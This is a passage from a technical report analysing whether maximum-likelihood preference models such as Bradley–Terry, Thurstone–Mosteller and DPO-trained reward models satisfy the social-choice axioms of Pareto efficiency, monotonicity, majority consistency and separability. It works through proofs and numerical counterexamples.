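Both factors are positive. For a third alternative x, the wins of a and b over x change it by

(n(a, x) − n(b, x)) · (ln F(u(b) − u(x)) − ln F(u(a) − u(x))),

and their losses to x by

(n(x, b) − n(x, a)) · (ln F(u(x) − u(a)) − ln F(u(x) − u(b))).

These factors are also all positive. The exchange gives the more successful alternative the higher utility, so the fit improves. That is impossible if the original utilities already gave the best fit.

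Here is the exchange with numbers, for a Bradley–Terry model with u(c) = 0.

| Pair | Result | Log-likelihood with u(a) = 0, u(b) = 1 | Log-likelihood with u(a) = 1, u(b) = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a against b | 6 : 4 | −9.133 | −7.133 |
| a against c | 7 : 3 | −6.931 | −6.133 |
| b against c | 5 : 5 | −8.133 | −6.931 |
| Total | | −24.197 | −20.197 |

The exchange raises the log-likelihood by 4, which makes the data about 55 times as probable. The old utilities therefore weren't the MLE, and the new ones aren't either.

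The argument holds even if F is not log-concave, differentiable or continuous, and even if the MLE is not unique, so it also covers the heavy-tailed Cauchy model. But F must be strictly increasing. Suppose instead that F is exactly 1/2 for gaps smaller than 1 and jumps to 0.7 at a gap of 1, and that a beat b six times out of ten. A probability of 0.5 fits this record slightly better than 0.7 does, so every gap smaller than 1 is optimal, including gaps that put a below b.

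The theorem allows a tie between a and b, but a tie is impossible in the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller models because F has a positive slope at 0. If a and b were tied, raising a slightly and lowering b by the same amount would increase the likelihood, for the same reasons as in the exchange.

The axiom requires nothing when no MLE exists. Adding a penalty on the sum of the squared utilities ensures that an estimate exists, and the proof still applies because swapping two utilities does not change that sum.

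Other rules also satisfy Pareto efficiency. If a dominates b, it has more wins, so ranking by win totals puts it higher. The Copeland rule does too, because a beats b by majority, along with every third alternative that b beats. Under the Kemeny rule, swapping a and b in any ranking that puts b above a reduces the number of contradicted comparisons, so no such ranking can be optimal. Pareto efficiency is therefore a minimum standard and gives no reason to prefer one of these rules to another.

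### Unanimous rankings and equal records

Taken literally, the definition misses some cases where all voters agree. Suppose two voters rank three alternatives a, b, c and a third voter ranks them c, a, b. All three put a above b, but a does not dominate b, because the definition requires a to have strictly more wins against c than b has, and each of them beat c twice and lost to it once. The same happens whenever there is a third alternative that no voter places between a and b.

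The exchange argument still works if the inequalities for third alternatives are weak, that is, if n(a, x) ≥ n(b, x) and n(x, a) ≤ n(x, b). The comparisons between a and b still raise the likelihood, and no other term lowers it. One strict inequality anywhere is enough. Allowing weak inequalities matters for sparse datasets, because if strict ones were required, a single alternative that nobody compared with either a or b would stop the axiom from applying.

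If all voters give complete rankings and put a above b, the weak version always holds, since a voter who ranks b above x must also rank a above x. So the fit meets the requirement Ge and colleagues set for voters with complete rankings, that a unanimous preference must carry over to the result. They note that every standard voting method meets it. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) had already used a similar exchange on the rankings themselves. In that paper, a *swap-dominates* b if every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. Unanimity is the extreme case, in which the exchanged rankings never occur. Swap-dominance also implies the weak inequalities for pairwise counts.

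All this assumes that each alternative's utility can be set independently. If utilities must be linear in known features, it may not be possible to swap the utilities of two alternatives, and the fitted ranking can contradict a unanimous preference.

It also matters whether people compared the same pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, state the axiom for voters who may each have compared only some pairs. It requires a to rank above b if every voter compared the two and preferred a. They point out that a Bradley–Terry fit, whenever it exists, satisfies the axiom with complete comparisons among three alternatives whose utilities can take any values.

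With incomplete comparisons, Pareto efficiency can fail even when utilities are unconstrained. Suppose one person ranks a above b and b above x, y and z, while another ranks x, y and z above a and a above b. Both compare a with b and choose a. The first person also compares b with each of x, y and z, and chooses b every time. The second compares a with each of x, y and z, and never chooses a. The Bradley–Terry fit puts b's utility about 0.58 above a's, although both people prefer a. If each had compared every pair, a and b would have had equal records against x, y and z, and a would have ranked higher.

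### Counts or shares

Because the definition compares counts, it may not apply when a and b were compared with a third alternative unequally often. An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Noothigattu and colleagues found the conditions on third alternatives too strict. In the reviewer's example, a beat b 100 times and lost once. Against x, a had 2 wins and 100 losses, and b had 1 win and 99 losses. The reviewer thought that a should clearly rank above b, but a has one more loss to x than b does, so a doesn't dominate b. The Bradley–Terry fit does rank a above b, putting x about 3.5 above a and a about 3.9 above b, but the axiom doesn't require it to.

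Another reviewer suggested using ratios or differences instead of counts. Suppose a beat b many times and lost to it once. Suppose also that a won 99 of its 100 comparisons with x, while b won 10,000 of its 100,000 comparisons with x. By any reasonable standard a is better, but b has far more wins over x.

In the *Author Response* published by NeurIPS, Noothigattu and colleagues argued that the definition is meant for pooled answers from people who each follow a random utility model, and that its demanding conditions are appropriate there. They accepted that the first reviewer's example made sense and said it resembled majority consistency. They thought a condition on ratios might hold if the data were first rescaled so that every pair counted equally, though they said this could do harm in other examples. The published definition keeps the strict inequalities between counts.

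An ordinary fit does not always satisfy the version with shares, as this dataset demonstrates.

| Pair | Result |
| --- | --- |
| a against b | 6 : 4 |
| a against x | 9 : 1 |
| a against y | 20 : 80 |
| b against x | 80 : 20 |
| b against y | 1 : 9 |
| x against y | 100 : 100 |

In this example, a won most of its comparisons with b, and won a larger share than b did against both x (90% to 80%) and y (20% to 10%). Yet Bradley–Terry gives b a utility about 1.4 higher than a's. The 200 evenly split comparisons between x and y keep their utilities close together, so the fit can't account for how much better a and b both did against x than against y. It mostly follows the larger samples, in which a lost badly to y and b won easily against x.

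Ranking alternatives by wins minus losses is no safer. If a won 550 of its 1,000 comparisons with x and b won all 99 of its comparisons with x, a's difference is 100 and b's is 99, but b looks much stronger. Even if a also beat b in 6 of their 10 direct comparisons, the Bradley–Terry fit still ranks b higher.

Rescaling solves the problem with shares if people have compared every pair. Once all pairs have the same weight, a higher share means a higher count, so the exchange proof applies directly. But in the cycle at the start of this section, rescaling gives each of the two single comparisons as much weight as a's hundred wins over b. All three alternatives then tie, which is the result that made the first definition unacceptable.

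With unlimited data, shares work without rescaling for Bradley–Terry when both members of each pair are drawn independently from one distribution over the alternatives, which need not be uniform. For this case, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the Borda result, in which the fit ranks each alternative by its chance of beating an opponent drawn from that distribution. Some alternatives may appear a thousand times as often as others, but all of them face the same mix of opponents. So a ranks above b if it wins a majority against b and has a higher share of wins than b against every third alternative. In the table above, by contrast, most of a's comparisons were with y and most of b's were with x.

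## Monotonicity: an added win must not hurt the winner

Unlike Pareto efficiency, which concerns a single dataset, monotonicity concerns what happens when the data change. Another win for a over b is evidence for a and against b, so it would be perverse for a to do worse because of it.

### Three versions of the axiom

Noothigattu and colleagues define a strong version. Take two datasets, each with a unique MLE, that are identical except that a has more wins over b in the second. Let u be the fitted utilities for the first and v those for the second. Monotonicity requires, for every alternative x,

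v(a) − v(x) ≥ u(a) − u(x) and v(b) − v(x) ≤ u(b) − u(x).

So a's position relative to every other alternative improves or stays the same, and b's worsens or stays the same. In particular, a never drops below an alternative that it was above.

The weak version only requires that the gap between a and b not shrink, so both can still fall behind c if b falls further. Winner monotonicity, the usual version for elections, requires that a stay first if it was already first. It doesn't protect an alternative in second place. Ge and colleagues prove that a modified Copeland rule satisfies winner monotonicity.

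Ranking by win totals satisfies the strong version, since an added win for a raises a's total and changes no other total. In a fitted model, an added win can change all the utilities, as happens in the Bradley–Terry fit to the first example in this report when a wins ten more comparisons with b.

| Fitted gap | a against b 6 : 4 | a against b 16 : 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a above b | 0.15 | 0.99 |
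| a above c | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| b above c | 1.03 | 0.66 |

No new comparison involved c, but its estimate fell relative to a's and rose relative to b's. Most of the information about c comes from its losses to a and b, and the estimates of both have changed.

### Why the gap between a and b is easy

Suppose the second dataset has k extra wins of a over b. For any utilities w, its log-likelihood is

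L(w) + k · ln F(w(a) − w(b)),

where L is the log-likelihood for the first dataset. If the gap were smaller in v than in u, the extra term would be smaller at v. L can't be larger at v, because u maximises it. So v would fit the second dataset worse than u does, but v is supposed to be the best fit.

This argument requires only that F is strictly increasing and that both fits are true optima. It holds however the model produces utilities. We can't conclude anything about c from it, because the extra term doesn't contain c's utility.

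### The proof for three alternatives

We fix a's utility at zero in both fits. We have just shown that b's utility does not rise when a wins more comparisons with b. We still need to show the same for c's utility.

For any number t, let ψ(t) be the best position for c when b is at t. The number of comparisons between a and b does not affect ψ, because those comparisons contribute a constant once the positions of a and b are fixed. Both datasets therefore have the same ψ.

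Next, ψ never decreases. Write G for ln F. The slope of the log-likelihood as c moves up has a part that comes from a, which doesn't depend on t, and a part that comes from b:

n(c, b) · G′(u(c) − t) − n(b, c) · G′(t − u(c)).

Log-concavity makes G concave, so G′ decreases. Raising t makes u(c) − t smaller, so the first term grows, and it makes t − u(c) larger, so the amount subtracted shrinks. The slope at c's old position was zero, so it is now zero or positive. Since the log-likelihood is also concave in u(c), the new best position is at least as high as the old one.

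So b moves down or stays put, and c follows it, which means a rises or stays level relative to both. Fixing b at zero instead gives the other half, because a then moves up or stays put, c follows it, and b falls or stays level relative to both.

### Any number of alternatives

With four alternatives, the best positions of c and d depend on each other. Noothigattu and colleagues call the general theorem their main result and prove it by moving whole groups at once. They assume that F is strictly increasing, log-concave and differentiable.

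We keep the utility of a at zero and call an alternative a *riser* if its utility is higher in v than in u. By the weak version, b is not a riser. To prove that there are no risers, we suppose for contradiction that some exist.

If we start from u and lift only the risers to their positions in v, L decreases, because u is the unique best fit to the first dataset.

We now make the same lift in the second dataset, with the other alternatives already at their positions in v. The gaps among risers, and between risers and a, change as before. The extra comparisons between a and b contribute the same as without the lift, because neither a nor b moves. Only the gaps between risers and the alternatives that fell or stayed differ, and each starts at least as wide as it did in the first dataset. A pair's contribution to the log-likelihood is a concave function of its gap, so the same widening adds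 no more when the gap starts wider. The lift lowered the likelihood in the first dataset, so it lowers it here too. But this lift ends at v, so undoing it would improve on v, which is impossible if v is the best fit. Hence there are no risers, and a mirrored argument covers b.

Monotonicity can fail when F is not log-concave. The Cauchy model satisfies Pareto efficiency, but its ln F curves upward in the lower tail. Suppose b beat a in 970 of 1,000 comparisons, a beat c in 11 of 20, and b and c split ten comparisons evenly. The Cauchy fit puts b about 9.2 above a and c about 0.09 below a. If a then wins another 140 comparisons with b, the new fit puts b only about 1.9 above a, but it also puts c 0.07 above a, so the added wins move a from second place to last. When b was far above c, c's even record against b had little influence on the fit, because heavy tails make large upsets unsurprising.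 With b nearer, the same record pulls c upward more strongly.

### A shorter proof for Bradley–Terry

Noothigattu and colleagues note that monotonicity is easier to check for Bradley–Terry and cite a proof by González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann (2014) in *Paired comparisons analysis*. It is easier because expected wins equal actual wins.

Let x be an alternative whose utility increased most from u to v. Relative to every opponent, x has risen or stayed level, so its chance of winning each comparison is at least as high as before. If x is neither a nor b, its record is unchanged, so its expected wins must be unchanged too. That is possible only if all its opponents rose by the same amount as x. Each opponent therefore also rose the most, and the same argument applies to it. Because the comparison graph is connected, repeating the argument eventually reaches a or b. It can't reach b, because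 if b had risen most, it would have more expected wins, from more comparisons, but its actual wins haven't changed. So a rose at least as much as any other alternative, as the strong version requires of a. The argument for b counts losses instead of wins.

According to Noothigattu and colleagues, the published proof does not generalise to other models. The chain argument extends to models where F is differentiable and strictly log-concave, if we replace win totals with the general condition that L has zero slope. Moving x up relative to its opponents lowers that slope, and an added loss lowers it further.

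### What respondents can and cannot count on

The axiom allows an added comparison between two alternatives to change the order of two others. Noothigattu and colleagues drew random datasets with four alternatives, varied the number of wins of b over c from 0 to 100, and plotted the Thurstone–Mosteller fits. As the theorem predicts, b rose and c fell throughout. In one of the three plotted datasets, a and d also swapped places. This is reasonable for a statistical estimate, since a result against b reflects better on the opponent once b appears stronger. Such swaps never happen when alternatives are ranked by win totals.

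Noothigattu and colleagues also interpret the theorem as a kind of participation incentive, because someone who compares a with b can be sure that the answer moves those two alternatives only in the intended direction. They argue that something similar holds for pooled data when one person comes to value a more. With high probability, a's fitted utility then rises relative to every other alternative, provided that the person answers many questions and every pair is compared the same number of times.

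Respondents can still gain by lying under a rule that satisfies strong monotonicity. Suppose each pair has ten comparisons, a beat both b and c 6:4, and b beat c 8:2. In the Bradley–Terry fit, a and b tie for first place with 12 wins each. One respondent, whose own ranking is b, a, c, truthfully chose a over c. Choosing c instead would have left a with 11 wins and put b alone in first place. Skipping the question would also have put b first. Strong monotonicity makes the lie effective, because taking a win away from a weakens it relative to b as well as c.

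### A method that fails: eigenvector weights

Some methods ask how many times better one alternative is than another. The answers form a table of ratios r(i, j), with r(j, i) = 1/r(i, j). The Analytic Hierarchy Process, a widely used decision procedure due to Thomas Saaty, usually turns such a table into weights w that satisfy

λ · w(i) = Σ r(i, j) · w(j),

where λ is the table's largest eigenvalue. Each alternative thus gets credit for its ratio over every other, multiplied by the other's weight. Csató and Petróczy (2021), in *On the monotonicity of the eigenvector method*, prove that this method violates monotonicity. In their example with six alternatives, raising r(1, 2) from 0.3 to 0.5, a change in favour of alternative 1, puts alternative 5 above it.

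| Alternative | Weight with r(1, 2) = 0.3 | Weight with r(1, 2) = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.96% | 6.95% |
| 2 | 5.49% | 4.52% |
| 3 | 5.33% | 4.94% |
| 5 | 6.91% | 6.99% |

Csató and Petróczy find the fall in alternative 1's own weight hard to explain, because all the weights depend on one another. The fall may come through alternative 3. Alternative 1 gets about 70% of its credit from being rated 8 times as good as alternative 3, which in turn gets more than half of its credit from being rated 5 times as good as alternative 2. When alternative 2 loses weight, so does alternative 3, and alternative 1 then gets less credit for its advantage over alternative 3. Alternative 5 depends much less on alternative 3.

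In 1914, Edmund Landau found a similar failure in eigenvector scores computed from a more general kind of table. Taking the geometric mean of each row of ratios avoids this failure, because a higher r(i, j) raises i's mean, lowers j's and leaves the others unchanged.

The failure is rare in practice. Csató and Petróczy checked all 24,137,569 tables with four alternatives on Saaty's scale, which runs from 1/9 to 9, moving one entry at a time to the next value, and found no violation. In random tables, a ranking violation was possible for about 0.5% with five alternatives and 1% with ten, but none of the nearly consistent tables had one. Their example of the failure is also very inconsistent. These results are reassuring for careful individual judgements, but less so for sports results, which are often inconsistent.

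### When alternatives share parameters

Like the proof of Pareto efficiency, the monotonicity theorem requires that utilities can be adjusted freely. In a linear reward model, which computes utilities from features, one comparison can directly change the utilities of many alternatives. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which a win hurts the winner. Let a have features (1, 0), b have (2, 0) and c have (0, 1). A win of a over b is evidence that the first feature is bad, but a has that feature too, so the win lowers a's utility as well as b's.

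This can move the top-ranked alternative out of first place. Suppose a beat b once and c once, and we fit a Bradley–Terry model with a penalty of half the sum of the squared feature weights. The utilities are −0.07 for a, −0.14 for b and −0.41 for c. After a beats b twice more, they are −0.57, −1.14 and −0.51. Now c ranks first, although a has won all its comparisons and c has lost its only one. The gap between a and b still grew, as the weak version requires.

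Large language models show the same pattern. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, trained six Llama models with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a language model directly to comparisons between responses. After a training step on "y is better than z", y's score sometimes fell and z's sometimes rose. They then worked out which forms of monotonicity survive. Add the comparison with a small weight ε to a dataset, and let the parameters settle at the new optimum nearby. Then, to a first approximation,

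change in y's lead over z = ε · k · gᵀH⁻¹g,

change in y's own score = ε · k · hᵀH⁻¹g.

Here k is a positive number, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and g and h are the gradients of y's lead and y's score with respect to the parameters. If H is positive definite and g is not zero, the first expression is always positive. The second can have either sign because h and g may point in opposing directions, as in the linear example, where h is (1, 0) and g is (−1, 0).

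Bareilles and colleagues prove the weak version locally for a wide class of smooth models, including direct preference optimization. For larger changes, they prove it when the loss is convex and has a strongly convex penalty. The earlier argument for the weak version doesn't need convexity if training reaches the global optimum, but training a large model isn't guaranteed to reach it. These results don't cover some losses. One variant, IPO, pulls the lead towards a fixed target of 1, so a further win can shrink a lead that is already above 1.

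Bareilles and colleagues give a sufficient condition for y's own score to rise and z's to fall. In a matrix with a row and a column for every possible response, no entry may exceed the diagonal entry in its row. Since the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, they consider this form of monotonicity very unlikely to hold for language models. They have not proved this, because the condition is not necessary, but the Llama results agree with their judgement.

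With free scores, the strong version holds again, even for graded answers such as "slightly better". *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of models for such answers and proves that, with a normal prior on the scores, an alternative's score rises whenever one of its existing results improves. The fitted scores always average zero, so the alternative gains relative to the average. Bareilles and colleagues prove that it also gains on every other alternative. This family of models includes Bradley–Terry but not Thurstone–Mosteller, which the theorem of Noothigattu and colleagues covers for yes-or-no answers.

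With graded answers, a new answer mildly in favour of a can reduce a's lead. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), which combines comparisons with ratings, proves that a new comparison increases a's lead if it favours a more strongly than the model predicted, and reduces it if less strongly. A plain win always increases the lead, because the model never gives a win a probability of one.

Some models can use features and remain monotone. Fageot and colleagues (2025) prove that a win never lowers an alternative's own score if the features satisfy a condition they call diffusion. The condition concerns the matrix of inner products between all pairs of feature vectors. When any positive constant is added to the diagonal of this matrix, its inverse must have no positive entries off the diagonal, and each diagonal entry of the inverse must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the others in its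 row. The features of a and b in the linear example don't meet this condition, but features that sort alternatives into separate classes do. For instance, a video's score could be a score for its channel plus an adjustment for that video. A win then also raises the scores of other videos from the same channel, including ones that nobody has compared yet.

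## Pairwise majority consistency: following the majority when it forms a ranking

Pairwise majority consistency requires a rule to follow the majority on every pair of alternatives whenever those majorities form a ranking. The condition is needed because majorities can form a cycle, with most answers favouring a over b, b over c, and c over a, and no ranking can agree with all three. Of the four axioms, this is the first that maximum likelihood estimation fails.

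### The axiom and two relatives

Suppose someone can list the alternatives as x₁, …, xₘ so that each beat every later one by majority, meaning that n(xᵢ, xⱼ) > n(xⱼ, xᵢ) whenever i < j. Noothigattu and colleagues then require

u(x₁) ≥ u(x₂) ≥ … ≥ u(xₘ)

in every MLE. A dataset has at most one such list, its *majority ranking*, since the results determine the order of every pair. The Kemeny rule satisfies the axiom because the majority ranking contradicts only the minority on each pair, and no ranking can contradict fewer comparisons. The Copeland rule satisfies it because the alternative in place k beats exactly the m − k alternatives below it.

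The axiom applies only when every pair of alternatives has been compared and has a strict majority, and the majorities contain no cycles. With many alternatives, these conditions may rarely hold. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that with only three people judging, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of alternatives grows.

*Condorcet consistency*, the Condorcet criterion applied to rankings, concerns only first place. An alternative that beats every other alternative by majority, called a Condorcet winner, must come first. *Majority consistency* is weaker. It requires an alternative to come first only if more than half of the voters rank it first. Such an alternative is always a Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet-consistent rule is also majority consistent. But a Condorcet winner may be ranked first by few voters. If two voters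 rank a, b, c, two rank c, b, a and one ranks b, a, c, then b beats both a and c by 3 to 2, although only one voter ranks it first.

Neither pairwise majority consistency nor Condorcet consistency implies the other, although Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, call the second a weaker version of the first. Condorcet consistency constrains the ranking less but applies to more datasets. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a Condorcet winner must exist when there are no majority cycles, whereas one can also exist alongside cycles. For example, if a beats b, c and d, while b beats c, c beats d and d beats b, Condorcet consistency requires a to be ranked first, but pairwise majority consistency allows any ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues describe a rule that enforces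 all majority results when there is no cycle and only unanimous ones otherwise. This rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency but can fail to put a Condorcet winner first. Conversely, a rule could always put the Condorcet winner first when there is one, yet violate pairwise majority consistency by ranking the other alternatives against the majority.

### A 10:1 result that overrides a 3:2 result

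Noothigattu and colleagues give a small counterexample. The table compares the observed shares of wins with those that the fitted models predict.

| Pair | Result | Observed share | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone–Mosteller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a against b | 3 : 2 | 60% | 42% | 41% |
| a against c | 3 : 2 | 60% | 78% | 77% |
| b against c | 10 : 1 | 91% | 83% | 83% |

The majority ranking is a, b, c, but the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller fits both rank b first. With a's score fixed at 0, the Bradley–Terry fit puts b at 0.316 and c at −1.256, and the Thurstone–Mosteller fit puts b at 0.217 and c at −0.751.

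To match the 10:1 result, a Bradley–Terry model needs b's utility to be ln 10 ≈ 2.30 above c's. If a's utility were higher than b's, the model would predict that a beats c at least 91% of the time, although a won only three of its five comparisons with c. Because the model assigns each alternative a single utility, it can't keep a close to both b and c when b and c are far apart. The best compromise puts a between them, which ranks b above a even though a narrowly beat b.

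We can see where the order switches by changing the number of times b beat c while keeping c's single win. These are the Bradley–Terry fits, again with a's score fixed at 0.

| Wins of b over c | Utility of b | Utility of c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.85 |
| 10 | 0.32 | −1.26 |
| 100 | 1.00 | −2.61 |

Monotonicity guarantees that b rises and c falls relative to a with every added win. At four wins, each pair has been compared five times, and a and b tie with six wins each. From the fifth win on, b ranks first. Under Thurstone–Mosteller, b overtakes a slightly earlier, at about the fourth win.

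However many times b beats c, b's lead over a stays below ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The fitted model must match a's actual total of six wins. When c's score is extremely low, the model expects a to win almost all five of its comparisons with c, which leaves just over one expected win in its five comparisons with b. The predicted probability that a beats b therefore approaches 20%, although a actually won 60% of those comparisons.

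A Condorcet winner can fail to rank first in a fitted model, but it can't rank last if F has a positive slope everywhere. If its utility were the lowest, the model would give it at most an even chance against every opponent. It would then have more wins than predicted in every pairing, so raising its utility would improve the fit.

### Why the failure is general

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood estimation violates the axiom whenever F is strictly increasing, strictly log-concave and differentiable. They start with a dataset in which a wins five of ten comparisons against b and five of ten against c, while b beats c in 100 of 101.

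Reflecting a's utility about the midpoint between b and c swaps the sizes of its gaps to b and c. The likelihood stays the same, because a has the same even record against both. If a is not already at the midpoint, strict concavity implies that the average of the original and reflected utilities, which has a at the midpoint, fits better than either. The best fit therefore puts a exactly halfway between b and c, and the hundred wins put b above c.

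There is no majority ranking yet, because a is tied with both rivals. If a gets a tiny fraction of an extra win over each, the majority ranking becomes a, b, c. But the estimates change continuously with the counts, so if the fraction is small enough, a stays near the midpoint and below b. Multiplying all counts by the same number turns the fractional wins into whole ones without changing the fit.

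### Exactly one in six for Bradley–Terry

To see how common violations are, Noothigattu and colleagues drew the three majority shares uniformly between 50% and 100%. Thurstone–Mosteller violated the axiom on 17.8% of these datasets and Bradley–Terry on 16.6%. These rates apply to data with the same number of comparisons for each pair, because shares alone determine the fit only when all pairs have equal weight. In that case, the exact rate for Bradley–Terry can be calculated from win totals.

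Let x be a's margin over b, meaning its wins minus its losses as a share of their comparisons. Let y be a's margin over c, and z be b's margin over c. If the majority ranking is a, b, c, all three margins are positive, and under this sampling they are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. On equal-count data, ranking by wins is the same as ranking by total margin:

a: x + y,  b: z − x,  c: −y − z.

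Since a's total is positive and c's is negative, c never passes a. The Bradley–Terry ranking can therefore differ from the majority ranking in only two ways. Either b passes a, which requires

z > 2x + y,

or c passes b, which requires

x > 2z + y.

They can't both happen, because c would then be above a. For a given z, the values of x and y that let b pass a form a right triangle with legs z/2 and z, whose area is z²/4. The average of z²/4 over z from 0 to 1 is 1/12. Swapping x and z turns one condition into the other, so c passes b with the same probability. The total is 1/6, or 16.7%, which matches the sampled figure. The Condorcet winner loses first place in half of the failures and stays first in the other half, where only the order below it is wrong.

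The Bradley–Terry fit can violate pairwise majority consistency even when every pair is compared equally often. Ge and colleagues write that the negative result of Noothigattu and colleagues depends strongly on comparing some pairs more often than others. That is true of the printed example, which has five, five and eleven comparisons, but the failure also occurs with complete ballots, which compare every pair equally often. Suppose two of five voters rank red, green, blue, and three rank blue, red, green. Then blue beats red 3:2 and green 3:2, and red beats green 5:0. Red has 7 wins in total, blue 6 and green 2, so the Bradley–Terry fit puts red about 0.31 above blue, although most voters rank blue first. On this dataset, the fit violates pairwise majority consistency, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency.

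The problem is not limited to Bradley–Terry. The midpoint proof still works if a splits 101 comparisons with each rival instead of ten and then takes a tiny fraction of a win from each, which keeps the counts equal. Ge and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry with unrestricted utilities follows the Borda count, which fails the axiom. They prove that the failure also occurs, with equal counts, when utilities must be linear in features.

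### Is the override a defect?

Noothigattu and colleagues regard their counterexample as a trade-off rather than a pathology, because the model respects a strong preference even if this overrides a majority elsewhere. They also say that such examples may reveal contexts where these models are unsuitable. But Nasipuri and colleagues consider it obvious that a ranking based on human feedback should agree with majority preferences.

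Whether to follow the majorities depends largely on whether they are accidents of a small sample. If a random utility model with a single set of utilities generated the answers, then a beats b more than half the time exactly when a's utility is higher, so with enough data the fit and the majorities agree. In a small dataset they may disagree, and the majority can easily be wrong. If a and b were equally good, a would still win at least three comparisons out of five half the time. It is therefore sensible to use results against c when comparing a and b. But the evidence for b is also weak, since the Bradley–Terry fit makes the data only about 9% more probable than the best fit in which a and b tie.

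If every count is multiplied by a thousand, so that a beats b 3,000 to 2,000, the fitted utilities don't change and b still ranks first. But chance no longer explains the majority for a, and the model is plainly false, since it predicts that a wins 42% of the time when a won 60%. Overriding the majority then has to be defended as the result of a voting rule, because no single set of utilities generated the answers.

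Borda may well suit groups that want a compromise nobody strongly dislikes. In the example with colours, every voter ranks red first or second, while two of the five rank blue last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Borda as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement, but mentions as a drawback that it can underweight an intense majority preference. It is less clear that Borda respects strength of preference, because a 5:0 result shows that everybody prefers red to green, but not by how much. The three voters who put blue first may care a great deal about blue over red and hardly at all about red over green.

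Overriding the majority also makes the choice between blue and red depend on green. If green were not available, blue would win 3:2. The minority can exploit this. Suppose the two voters who favour red really rank blue second and green last. On honest ballots, blue would have 8 points and red 7. The two voters get red elected by pretending to prefer green to blue. The Copeland and Kemeny rules would still put blue first, because blue beats both rivals by majority whether or not the two voters lie.

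When a rule pools people's opinions, failing pairwise majority consistency seems a real drawback where people expect majorities to decide, and a smaller one where they want broad agreement. A rule that follows majorities also has drawbacks, including that it violates separability, which requires that if the rule ranks one alternative above another on each of two datasets, it also does so on the merged dataset.

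Systems that produce varied outputs may have another reason to depart from the axiom. Xiao and colleagues point out that if three of five people prefer one response from a language model and two prefer another, always giving the majority's response ignores the other two people. They suggest giving the responses 60% and 40% of the time instead. This still gives the majority's choice the higher probability, but with more than two alternatives, proportionality can conflict with following the majority. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), which seeks outcomes proportional to the groups in a population, studies a family of randomised rules with a parameter β. It proves that every rule with a finite β violates pairwise majority consistency and only the limiting rule satisfies it.

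### When a reward model does follow the majority

Xiao and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency if exactly one person judges each pair of responses. They say developers usually collect only one label per pair, since a second would double the cost. They argue that this explains why reinforcement learning from human feedback works well in practice, even though the Bradley–Terry fit behind it fails these basic axioms in general.

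When each pair is compared once, an alternative's number of wins is the number of opponents it beats, which is its Copeland score. Bradley–Terry ranks alternatives by their number of wins when all pairs have equal counts, so here it gives the Copeland order. The example with the 10:1 result can't arise, because every result is 1:0.

This argument has a gap, but it is easy to repair. If single labels form a majority ranking, the top alternative has never lost, so no MLE exists. The same is true whenever there is a Condorcet winner. Taken literally, the theorem therefore covers only datasets without an estimate. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) repeats the result in its survey of related work without mentioning the gap. Adding a small penalty on the squares of the utilities fixes the problem and still ranks alternatives by win total. The definition that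 Ge and colleagues use for datasets without an MLE also fixes it.

A more serious limitation is that the "majority" on each pair is one person. If we pick one of the five voters from the colour example at random for each pair, the answers reproduce the true majority ranking with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 1 = 36%. With probability 40%, red beats both rivals and comes first alone, and otherwise the three labels form a cycle and all colours tie. The fit follows the labels, but they are a poor guide to what most people want. The theorem therefore does little to explain why the resulting language models would satisfy a majority of their users.

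Xiao and colleagues concede that the agreement with majorities is largely an accident of cost. For data with several labels per pair, they propose replacing all the comparisons on a pair with a single win for the majority's choice. In the notation used here, the fit then maximises

Σ ln F(u(x) − u(y)),

with the sum running over the pairs in which x beat y by majority, and with F logistic. This turns any complete set of majority results into a dataset with one comparison per pair, so the utilities follow the Copeland order. On complete rankings without ties, the method therefore satisfies all three majority axioms. The missing maximum needs the same repair as before.

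In the counterexample with the 10:1 result, the new loss treats all three results alike. With a penalty of half the sum of the squared utilities, the fit puts a at 0.59, b at 0 and c at −0.59. This restores the majority ranking, but the gap between b and c is now the same as the gap between a and b. That is a drawback if the size of the rewards matters, as it does when training balances reward against staying close to the original model. The method also needs several labels for every pair, which Xiao and colleagues name as its main limitation. It reproduces Copeland only when each response can have any utility. Under linear rewards, the same loss still satisfies pairwise majority consistency, but not Pareto efficiency.

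## Separability: keeping agreement when datasets are merged

Suppose two hospitals each collect comparisons of patients, and a model fitted to each hospital's data ranks a above c. If the hospitals add up their counts and fit one model, we would expect a to stay above c. Separability, as Noothigattu and colleagues define it, requires this. If a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of one dataset and an MLE of another both assign a strictly higher utility to a than to c, then every MLE of the merged dataset must do the same. Maximum likelihood estimation fails this axiom, although it meets a weaker condition with almost the same wording.

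### Three conditions that share a name

Many authors call separability "consistency", but they also use that word for other conditions. The conditions differ in how much the two datasets must have in common before a condition constrains the result for the merged data.

| Condition | If both datasets give | the merged dataset must give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency for utilities | the same utilities | those utilities |
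| Consistency for rankings | the same ranking | that ranking |
| Separability | the same order on one pair | that order on the pair |

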